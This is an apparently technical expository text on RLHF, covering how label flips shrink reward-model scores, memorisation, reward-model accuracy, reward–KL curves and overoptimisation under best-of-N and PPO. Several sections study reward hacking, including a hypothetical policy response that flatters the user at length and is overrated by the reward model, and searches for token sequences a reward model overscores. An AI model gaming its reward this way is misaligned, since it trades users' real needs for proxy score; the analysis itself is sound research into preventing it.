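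In the beach example, the vague, fair and good summaries have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose labellers compare all three pairs equally often and 25% of the labels flip. The best-fitting scores become 0, 0.43 and 0.85. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the good summary 18% of the time instead of 34%, and its true expected reward falls from 1.06 to 0.72. Clean labels would have given the same policy at β = 2.35. The rule predicts 2, but it is accurate only for small gaps between scores. Lowering β to 0.43 would restore the original policy, so an engineer who tunes β by looking at the outputs may correct for random flips without knowing about them.

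Adjusting β works less well when the flip rate varies between prompts. If labellers flip 5% of labels on trivia questions and 35% on legal ones, small reward gaps shrink to 90% of their true size on trivia questions and to 30% on legal ones. The same true improvement then earns three times as much proxy reward on trivia questions, so no single β corrects the shrinkage on both.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so best-of-4 still earns an average of 1.21 in the beach example after the flips. More generally, Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model can distort the true reward and still pick the best response, as long as it preserves the order.

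Flipped labels can change how a reward model ranks responses that labellers never compared directly. Suppose four responses are worth 0, 1.5, 3 and 4, and labellers compare the 0 with the 1.5, the 1.5 with the 3, and the 0 with the 4. Without flips, the fit recovers all four values. With 25% flips, each gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.66 and the gap of 4 shrinks to 1.05, so the scores become 0, 0.66, 1.32 and 1.05. Best-of-N then picks the response worth 3 over the one worth 4, even with unlimited labels for these three pairs. Comparing those two responses directly would restore the correct order, but Sun and colleagues note that preference datasets typically compare each response only once.

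### The cost in labels

With finite data, flipped labels also make the scores less certain. Suppose labellers prefer one response 55% of the time. Measuring that preference at two standard errors above 50% takes about 400 labels. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the measured preference drops to 52.5%, and reaching two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels.

In general, a label on a nearly tied pair carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as it would without flips. A flip rate of 10% therefore raises the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.6, a rate of 25% by a factor of 4, and a rate of 40% by a factor of 25. Clear pairs lose even more. For any pair, the remaining share of the information is

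(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / (p'(1 − p'))

With p = 0.9 and ε = 25%, this is 0.11, so the same precision takes about nine times as many labels. Clean labels on such a pair are nearly unanimous, so flips add a lot of variation.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on ε for a corrected form of DPO. The error is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) times the square root of the ratio of parameters to labels. To keep the bound fixed, the number of labels must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof assumes that the flip rate ε is known and that the policy's log probabilities are linear in features of the text, up to normalisation.

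Losing three quarters of the information may not lower accuracy by much. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that doubling their summarisation data raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, losing three quarters of the information, which is like halving the data twice, would lower accuracy by about 2 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points on average, the same loss would lower accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

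The √log M curve also suggests that losing data lowers reward only slightly. If peak gold reward were proportional to √log M, cutting 300,000 labels to an effective 75,000 would lower it by 6%, and cutting them to 12,000 would lower it by 14%. These figures are rough because the fitted curve also has a constant term and Aouad and colleagues did not add label flips.

### Memorised labels

Shrinkage happens only if the reward model pools similar pairs. Most pairs have a single label, so a frequency such as 70% appears only across many similar pairs. A large network can instead fit each label separately. A wrong label then reverses the gap on its own pair, possibly by a wide margin, and may distort the scores of similar text. The logistic loss makes this more likely because, on every pass through the data, it gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions.

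*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, says that the company's reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. Cohere therefore trained them for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on about 350,000 better ones.

Pan and colleagues argue that ordinary training inevitably memorises noise, because it minimises the expected loss on wrong labels as well as correct ones. This doesn't quite establish the claim, since minimising the same loss with unlimited data gives the shrunken probabilities derived above, which still favour the better response wherever fewer than half the labels are wrong. In their experiments, ordinary training had a higher squared error on clean test labels than every noise-aware method they tried. But shrunken predictions would also raise squared error, so the result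 doesn't show how much the model memorised.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation more directly. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on each of 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 subsets. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the recorded choice, minus the average for the other 5 models. They did this for two sets of human preferences, with 57,900 and 137,000 pairs.

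Most pairs had low memorisation scores, because the models predicted them well either way. High scores were more common where the user had expressed a strong preference, which Verhoeven and colleagues consider a waste of the model's capacity. (In the smaller dataset, the training loss itself used the strength of the preference, which may explain part of this.)

Their evidence about which model wrote each response is more relevant to wrong labels. The smaller dataset contained responses from 21 language models, and the reward models learned which of them users tended to like. When a user preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong if they hadn't trained on it and did much better if they had. Some of these preferences were probably sound and others mistaken, and a model can memorise either. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong,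 so the study can't show how many errors the models memorised.

### Systematic bias

More data makes a reward model less prone to memorising wrong labels, because each wrong label has more correct neighbours, but it doesn't correct a bias that labellers share. Suppose labellers follow Bradley–Terry but act as if the longer response had 1.5 extra points. A short response that is truly 1 point better then looks 0.5 points worse, and labellers pick it 38% of the time. With a million labels, the reward model will estimate this gap of −0.5 very precisely. Both PPO and best-of-N will then favour the longer response, and changing β won't fix this because the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

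Verhoeven and colleagues found that on unseen pairs, their reward models relied too much on simple features such as length and whether the response complied with the request. The models also picked up a quirk of how one dataset was collected. They did worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

Randomly flipping labels can strengthen a reward model's existing reliance on response length. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping a random share of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. If noise only shrank all scores by the same factor, this correlation would not change. It may have risen because almost every pair provides some evidence about length, while subtler qualities appear in fewer pairs and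 are harder to learn from noisy labels.

### Reward-model accuracy under injected noise

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. It ignores the size of the gap between the scores, so shrinking the gap alone doesn't affect it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports this pattern. The researchers flipped labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, even as the predicted preference probabilities moved towards 50%.

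Their detailed figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 92–95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and on a set of Chatbot Arena votes, but only 79–93% on HH-RLHF. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means being right about 55% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the model has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. On HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter base model lost the most, as one might expect from memorisation, but a chat-tuned model of the same size lost the least.

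Flipping labels had one apparent benefit, better calibration. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the reward model's calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The original reward model was overconfident, and the flips reduced its confidence.

When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the reward model's choice changed on 11% of test pairs. Some choices would also change if the model were retrained on clean labels with a different random seed. The average gap halved at a swap rate of about 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and about 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula for p' predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and earlier for large ones, which is consistent with the smaller model's result but not the larger one's. However, the 33% figure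 comes from a fitted curve, because Wu tested no rates between 30% and 50%. The share of confident wrong predictions did not rise with the swap rate, which suggests shrinkage more than memorisation, but this may be because Wu trained for only one pass.

The effect of label noise also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear ones left most of it intact. This is surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair gets more weight in the loss. Reversing every close pair also exaggerates real labelling errors, since labellers get many close pairs wrong but not all.

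Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied labels that record the strength of a preference on a seven-point scale, from much worse to much better. Their reward model learns where the boundaries between the seven levels lie. They trained it on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random levels, and tested it on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. A random level has three chances in seven of favouring the wrong response and one in seven of being a tie. Leaving out ties, we can convert the share of replaced labels into an equivalent flip rate:

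| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy falls gradually and then collapses as the labels lose all information, much as in the experiments with two-way labels. Even when every label was moved up or down by one level, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. But a one-level shift never reverses a preference, so this shows only that the model tolerates errors in the strength of preferences. Differences of a few points may also be due to chance. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, for example, accuracy was higher with three quarters of the labels replaced (72%) than with half replaced (62%).

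Errors in the test labels make the measured drop in a reward model's accuracy smaller than the true drop. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random and the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)a. With 20% of test labels wrong, a perfect reward model scores 80%, and a true drop of 10 percentage points is measured as a drop of 6.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the tuned policy?

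Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they tuned one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward, then calculated the first policy's improvement in gold reward as a fraction of the second's.

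Proxies with higher accuracy produced better policies on average. The correlation between accuracy and the share of the improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy explained about 57% and 41% of the variation. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. The exact correlations may not hold in other settings, because the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models and some of the gold models were trained on many flipped labels.

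Other studies also found a loose connection between reward model accuracy and policy quality. *It Takes Two* (2024) compared ten reward models for StackExchange question answering, which varied in quality because they were trained on different amounts of data. Better reward models gave better policies up to a point, after which further gains in accuracy made no difference. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which used separate models to judge relevance, factuality and completeness, reports that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites such findings as evidence that accuracy alone may not show how good a reward model is for RLHF.

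Shrinkage could explain some of these results. At a fixed β, a reward model with wider gaps moves the policy further from the reference model. A reward model that is more accurate because it learned from cleaner labels probably also has wider gaps, so the policy may drift too far. The less accurate model then has an advantage that would disappear if the researchers tuned β separately for each model. Shrinkage can't explain the variation Wen and colleagues found, because they set β to 0 for PPO.

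Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the errors are. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with their seven-level model on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, with an average score gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction, while the seven-level model made 282, with an average gap of 0.50. Some of that difference may reflect the scale of the scores, but PPO would respond much more to a large wrong gap than to a small one.

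Which pairs the reward model gets wrong also matters. In the beach example, suppose reward model A swaps the scores of the vague and fair summaries, while reward model B swaps those of the fair and good ones. Each ranks two of the three pairs correctly. With best-of-4, the true reward is 0.70 under A and 0.98 under B. With best-of-64, the samples almost always include the good summary, so the true reward is 2.00 under A but 1.00 under B, which still scores the fair summary highest. The better reward model therefore depends on how hard one optimises.

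Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they built test sets from responses of different quality. For best-of-N, the reward model's accuracy predicted the result best when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, which optimised harder, it predicted the result best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones. Testing on more responses per prompt also improved the predictions, even with the same annotation budget.

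## How does true quality change as a model moves away from its reference?

As tuning moves a policy away from its reference model, the true quality of its responses usually rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, and often falls if tuning continues. Researchers show this by plotting gold reward against the KL divergence K. Each point on this reward–KL curve is one policy, such as best-of-N at a particular N or PPO after a particular number of steps. The reward–KL frontier is the highest reward that any policy can reach at each K.

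The beach example gives the frontier for a reward model without errors. The gain over the reference model is 0.26 at K = 0.07, 0.56 at 0.30, 1.09 at 1.06 and 1.50 at 2.30. The first 0.3 nats account for more than a third of the total gain, and the last 1.2 nats for just over a quarter. Each gain is within 6% of √K, and a similar square-root law holds for many other rewards.

### The ceiling for Gaussian rewards

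Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The derivation of the optimal policy q showed that expected reward − β × K equals β log Z minus a penalty that is never negative. For any policy, then,

expected reward ≤ β × K + β log Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, which for a normal distribution is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Substituting this and subtracting μ from both sides gives

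gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, however the policy came about, so we can pick the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is β = σ/√(2K), at which the two terms are equal and add up to

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A KL divergence of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and 8 nats at most 4σ. Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. A gain of 4σ makes the average response as good as the best of 32,000 responses from the reference model. The optimal policy q reaches this limit by shifting the bell curve upwards without changing its width.

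Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same ceiling for any reward whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's, and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. The result also limits losses. At K = 0.5, a policy's average gold reward can't fall more than one standard deviation below the reference model's, even if the reward model is completely wrong.

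Real rewards are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. For such prompts, the formula with the measured σ probably overstates what a policy can gain.

Best-of-N comes close to the ceiling when the reward model is perfect. With N = 16, K is 1.83 nats, which puts the ceiling at 1.92σ, and the best of 16 normal draws averages 1.77σ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified language model, that best-of-N approaches the optimal policy at the same KL divergence in the limit. In the examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), best-of-N also has nearly the highest win rate possible for its K.

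### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured the curve for imperfect proxies in their gold-reward experiment, which used noise-free labels. They also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this gave noisier results. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and PPO ran without a KL penalty in nearly all runs. They rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1 and an average of 0 for the reference model.

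The proxy reward kept rising in both methods, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for √K, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N: d(a − b × d)

PPO: d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods and reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula can't be right very close to the reference model, because its slope there is infinite.

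For best-of-N, the formula is a√K − bK, the square-root law minus a penalty proportional to K. If the gold scores were normally distributed and the proxy perfect, a could be at most √2, or about 1.41, and b would be 0. Mroueh derives a similar bound for the KL-regularised policy, assuming that the reward model overestimates quality by more as the policy moves away from the reference. This bound is the square-root ceiling minus a term proportional to a KL divergence.

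Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-N, the slope with respect to d is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d where the maximum occurs.) For PPO, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·e^(a/b − 1).

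Past the peak, PPO's fitted curve falls more slowly than that of best-of-N. This table gives the gold reward as a share of each curve's own maximum:

| K as a multiple of K at the peak | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal K loses less true quality than stopping at twice the ideal, so an engineer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop early. We can't tell from the table which method is better, because the two peaks have different heights and lie at different values of K.

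Larger proxies overoptimised less. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy. For PPO, a was nearly the same for all proxies, but b fell as proxy size increased, which moves the peak further from the reference. For example, if b fell from a/2 to a/3, the formula's peak would move from 7.4 nats to 55. Using four times as many labels also improved the gold reward substantially, but training a proxy on the same labels four times didn't improve it at all.

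Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from tuning, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same K. The peak's position therefore seems to depend more on the reward model than on the policy.

The curves average over many prompts, and individual prompts can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

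The decline also appears on problems with known answers, where a gold model's mistakes can't explain it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used several reward models to apply best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance rose with N and then fell.

### Why equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and overoptimisation also began at a larger KL divergence. In best-of-N, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N. In PPO, each step updates the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

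Much of this extra divergence may have nothing to do with reward. In the beach example, suppose the reference model uses British and American spelling equally often, and spelling affects neither labellers' preferences nor the reward model's scores. Switching entirely to British spelling adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to a policy's divergence. If the policy otherwise matches the optimal policy at β = 1, its K rises from 0.30 to 0.99 and its gain stays at 0.56. An optimal policy with about the same K gains 1.09, almost twice as much.

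KL divergence therefore works well for comparing two stages of one method, but comparing PPO with best-of-N at equal KL overstates how much PPO has optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO initially needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-N's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

This comes from how PPO was trained rather than from the KL-regularised objective, whose optimal policy reaches its reward with the least possible divergence. Gao and colleagues had mostly set the penalty to zero, so nothing in the reward discouraged irrelevant drift. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given K but did not measurably raise the gold reward.

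### Independent errors reduce the gain but don't reverse it

Many inaccuracies in a reward model don't cause gold reward to decline when optimising against it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. The constant doesn't change which response best-of-N picks.

Random errors do reduce the gain in true quality. Suppose the proxy reward is a normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The proxy's standard deviation is then √(σ² + s²), so the highest of 16 proxy scores is on average 1.77 × √(σ² + s²) above the mean. On average, a fraction σ²/(σ² + s²) of that excess is real quality, and the rest is error.

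If s = σ, the winning response looks 2.50σ better than average but is only 1.25σ better, because half of the apparent gain is error. Best-of-6 would achieve about the same with a perfect reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

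But the gold reward keeps rising with N. The errors only flatten the curve, multiplying every point by σ/√(σ² + s²), which is 0.71 when s = σ. Gao and colleagues derive the same result and conclude that independent normal errors can't explain the decline they measured.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of true quality, that both are light-tailed (the chance of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially), and that true quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, true quality rises without limit as β approaches 0.

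### Errors among the highest scores

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are concentrated among the rare, high-scoring responses that optimisation favours. Suppose one response in 1,000 flatters the user at length instead of answering, and these responses are 2σ worse than average. A reward model that scored them above all others but ranked the rest correctly would still be 99.8% accurate on random pairs from the reference model.

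Best-of-16 rarely meets such a response. With N = 1,000, at least one appears 63% of the time, and the reward model then always picks a flattering one. The gains in gold reward are:

| N | K (nats) | Ceiling | No errors | Independent errors, s = σ | One rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 1.25σ | 1.71σ |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 1.77σ | 2.08σ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 2.29σ | −0.07σ |
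| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ | 2.72σ | −2.00σ |

The reward model with the rare flaw does better than the one with independent errors up to N = 100, but much worse at N = 1,000. It would score far higher on a test of ordinary responses, which is one more reason why accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the tuned policy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion for the optimal KL-regularised policy. If a reward model assigns the right overall spread of scores but puts some responses in the wrong order, the effect of misranking a response grows exponentially with its score. In their calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate K.

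A similar calculation for best-of-10 shows that ranking errors matter much more among the better responses. With a perfect reward model, best-of-10 beats a random reference response 91% of the time. Reversing the reward model's ranking within the worse half of responses leaves the win rate at 91%, but reversing it within the better half lowers the win rate to 59%. In the latter case, the win rate approaches 50% as N grows.

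There are two main accounts of why real reward models err in this way. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the errors to the shift away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that produce a large error may themselves be undesirable, so that error and quality are not independent. These accounts are compatible, and both apply to the length example.

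Kwa and colleagues also show that removing average bias isn't enough. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for responses whose quality is within 1σ of the mean and zero for all others. Almost all the very highest scores then belong to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so even extreme selection yields responses no more than about 1σ above average.

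When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare, proxy reward can rise while true quality stays almost flat instead of falling, and a KL budget doesn't prevent this. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, then one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in 1,000 raises its average proxy reward by more than 1, with K at only about 0.013 nats. True quality barely moves because the other 99.9% of its responses are unchanged.

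Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. The best sequences they found were so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 nats and average proxy reward by only 0.02. They couldn't search all possible texts, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't guarantee them.

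Label noise probably contributes to the decline by making errors larger where the reward model has few examples. Label errors on common kinds of response can average out. But a heavily optimised policy produces responses that are rare in the reference model's output, so few training pairs resemble them and a handful of wrong labels can determine their scores. Khalaf and colleagues provide some support for this with an experiment in which they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 gold labels and applied best-of-N to 12,600 responses per prompt. Gold reward sometimes fell even with clean labels, but the decline was more pronounced when they flipped 25% of the labels or when the proxy had less data.

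Some of their curves rose and then fell, some fell from the start, and others stayed flat or fell before rising at large N. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the best-of-N curve has at most one turning point, but it seems to need an extra condition on how quality varies with the proxy score. Suppose quality rises with the score up to the top 1% of responses, is very low in most of that 1%, and is very high in the top 0.01%. Gold reward then rises, falls and rises again as N grows. A single peak is a reasonable default assumption, but the first decline may not be permanent.

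If the reward model fails because it hasn't seen the policy's new responses, collecting labels on them should help. Gao and colleagues calculated from their PPO formula that dividing a run into k equal stages, and training a new reward model before each, would raise the final gold reward by b × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of stages would therefore add the same amount. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the stages' distances add up to d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three.

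### How the number of labels limits the useful KL divergence

Gao and colleagues found that more labels raised the curve, but they did not find a clean formula for the effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The derivation uses a simplified model in which each of many possible responses has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses are suitable answers. The dataset contains M comparisons, and the policy may depend on them in any way.

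The limit from K is the ceiling σ√(2K) derived above. The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the labels reveal nothing about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Around 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and no policy can do better than always choosing the best of them. The average best of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, by the same algebra as before with log n in place of K. Together, the two limits give

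gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where the extra 1 allows for choosing a response that nobody compared.

A well-designed dataset can come close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives their full order. The policy then has fewer responses to choose from, only the square root of the number that the upper limit allows for. Taking a square root halves the logarithm, so for large M and K the gain is smaller than the limit by at most a factor of about √2.

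Bradley–Terry noise doesn't change the form of the law. In the same design, each response is compared many times, so its share of wins still roughly shows its rank. The proof covers only Bradley–Terry noise, but the same reasoning should hold for random flips at a rate below one half, because they pull every response's share of wins towards 50% without changing the order. The reasoning wouldn't hold for a bias that labellers share, because that does change the order.

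The law suggests setting K to about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of labels raises the suggested budget by only 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3. The exact budget is hard to calculate because nobody has measured p, which stands in for how well labels on one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 labels, the suggested budget is 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 0.01.

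The theory gives a flat limit past that budget, log(pM), and doesn't predict a decline. It defines each response's proxy reward as its expected gold reward given the labels, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average. The law therefore describes how high the curve can go, but explaining the fall after the peak requires the kinds of error described above.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 labels. A 4-billion-parameter reference model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts for the comparisons. They measured peak gold reward using best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

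With clean labels, √log M fitted the peaks closely for all three proxies, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest and 0.989 and 0.972 for the two larger ones. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.803. √log M is harder to distinguish from log M, because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 labels, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves have almost the same shape over that range. The difference in fit between them was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

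The noisy runs covered only the two smaller proxies, and about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. The trend persisted in these runs, but log M fitted the smallest proxy's peaks as well as √log M did (0.954 against 0.951). Noise may have lowered true quality despite the good fit, because each fit has its own constants, and a curve can keep its shape while every point on it is lower.

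The fits concern the height of the peak, not the K at which it occurs, so the rule for choosing a budget rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They tested best-of-N and the optimal KL-regularised policy, the latter by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, and got nearly the same fits for both. Both methods use KL divergence efficiently, but a PPO run that uses much of its K on changes irrelevant to the reward could reach log(pM) nats well before it has used all the information in the labels.

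## How does best-of-N behave with a noisy reward model?

With a noisy reward model, best-of-N usually beats a single sample when N is small, but a large N can make its answers worse by selecting rare responses that the reward model scores too highly. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether choosing N well solves this problem or best-of-N needs to be replaced.

### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

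The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N follows from ranks. Sort the reference model's possible responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share of probability at or below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below u with probability u^N, so the highest of them has density N × u^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N × u^(N−1), and K is the average logarithm of that factor:

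K = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the highest of N draws.

Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Otherwise it is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows this with a model that answers yes or no with equal probability. If the reward model prefers yes, the true K never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. In the beach example, best-of-64 has a true K of 2.29 nats, but the formula gives 3.17.

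The formula overstates K by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is one in a billion and N is 1,000, the error is below 0.002 nats. Probabilities this low are common for long chat replies. For short factual answers the probability is often higher, so the formula can make best-of-N look less efficient on a reward–KL plot than it is.

| N | K by the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Largest possible growth in error |
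|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.5 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 2.9 times |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 5.7 times |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 99.99% | 79 times |

Best-of-N's win rate against a single draw from the reference model can't exceed N/(N + 1), because that draw has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the best of all N + 1 draws.

The last column compares the reward model's average error on the responses best-of-N returns with E, its root-mean-square error on ordinary reference responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error is at most N/√(2N − 1) times E, or roughly √(N/2) times E. From N = 16 to N = 12,500, the KL divergence K rises less than fivefold, but this bound rises 27-fold. A modest KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is still accurate on the chosen responses.

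N is the only setting in best-of-N, so it controls both how extensively the method searches and how far it can drift from the reference model. If the reference model writes a good response once in 1,000 attempts, a 95% chance of drawing at least one requires about 3,000 samples. But with N = 3,000, best-of-N can also multiply the probability of a response that the reward model overrates by up to 3,000. Plain best-of-N has no equivalent of PPO's KL weight β, which an engineer can keep fixed while training for longer.

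### The best N when errors can fall anywhere

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. It measures regret, which is how far best-of-N falls short, in average true reward, of a better policy chosen as the target. The bound on regret depends on E and on a coverage coefficient C. C is the ratio of the target's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the target's own responses, so poor coverage makes it large. If the target always writes the good summary of the beach post, which the reference model writes with probability 0.10, C is 1/0.10 = 10.

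With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the bound is

regret ≤ C × log(1/E) / N + E × √N

It holds once N is somewhat larger than C × log(1/E). The first term reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as the target's responses. The second term is the growth in error shown in the table.

To find the best N, write A for C × log(1/E) and treat it as fixed. Setting the slope to zero gives −A/N² + E/(2√N) = 0, so

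N = (2A/E)^(2/3)

Doubling the error E divides the best N by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. For example, if A is 10 and E is 0.02, the best N is 100 and the bound is 0.30. If E rises to 0.04, the best N falls to 63 and the bound rises to 0.48. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these numbers illustrate the scaling and can't be used to set N.

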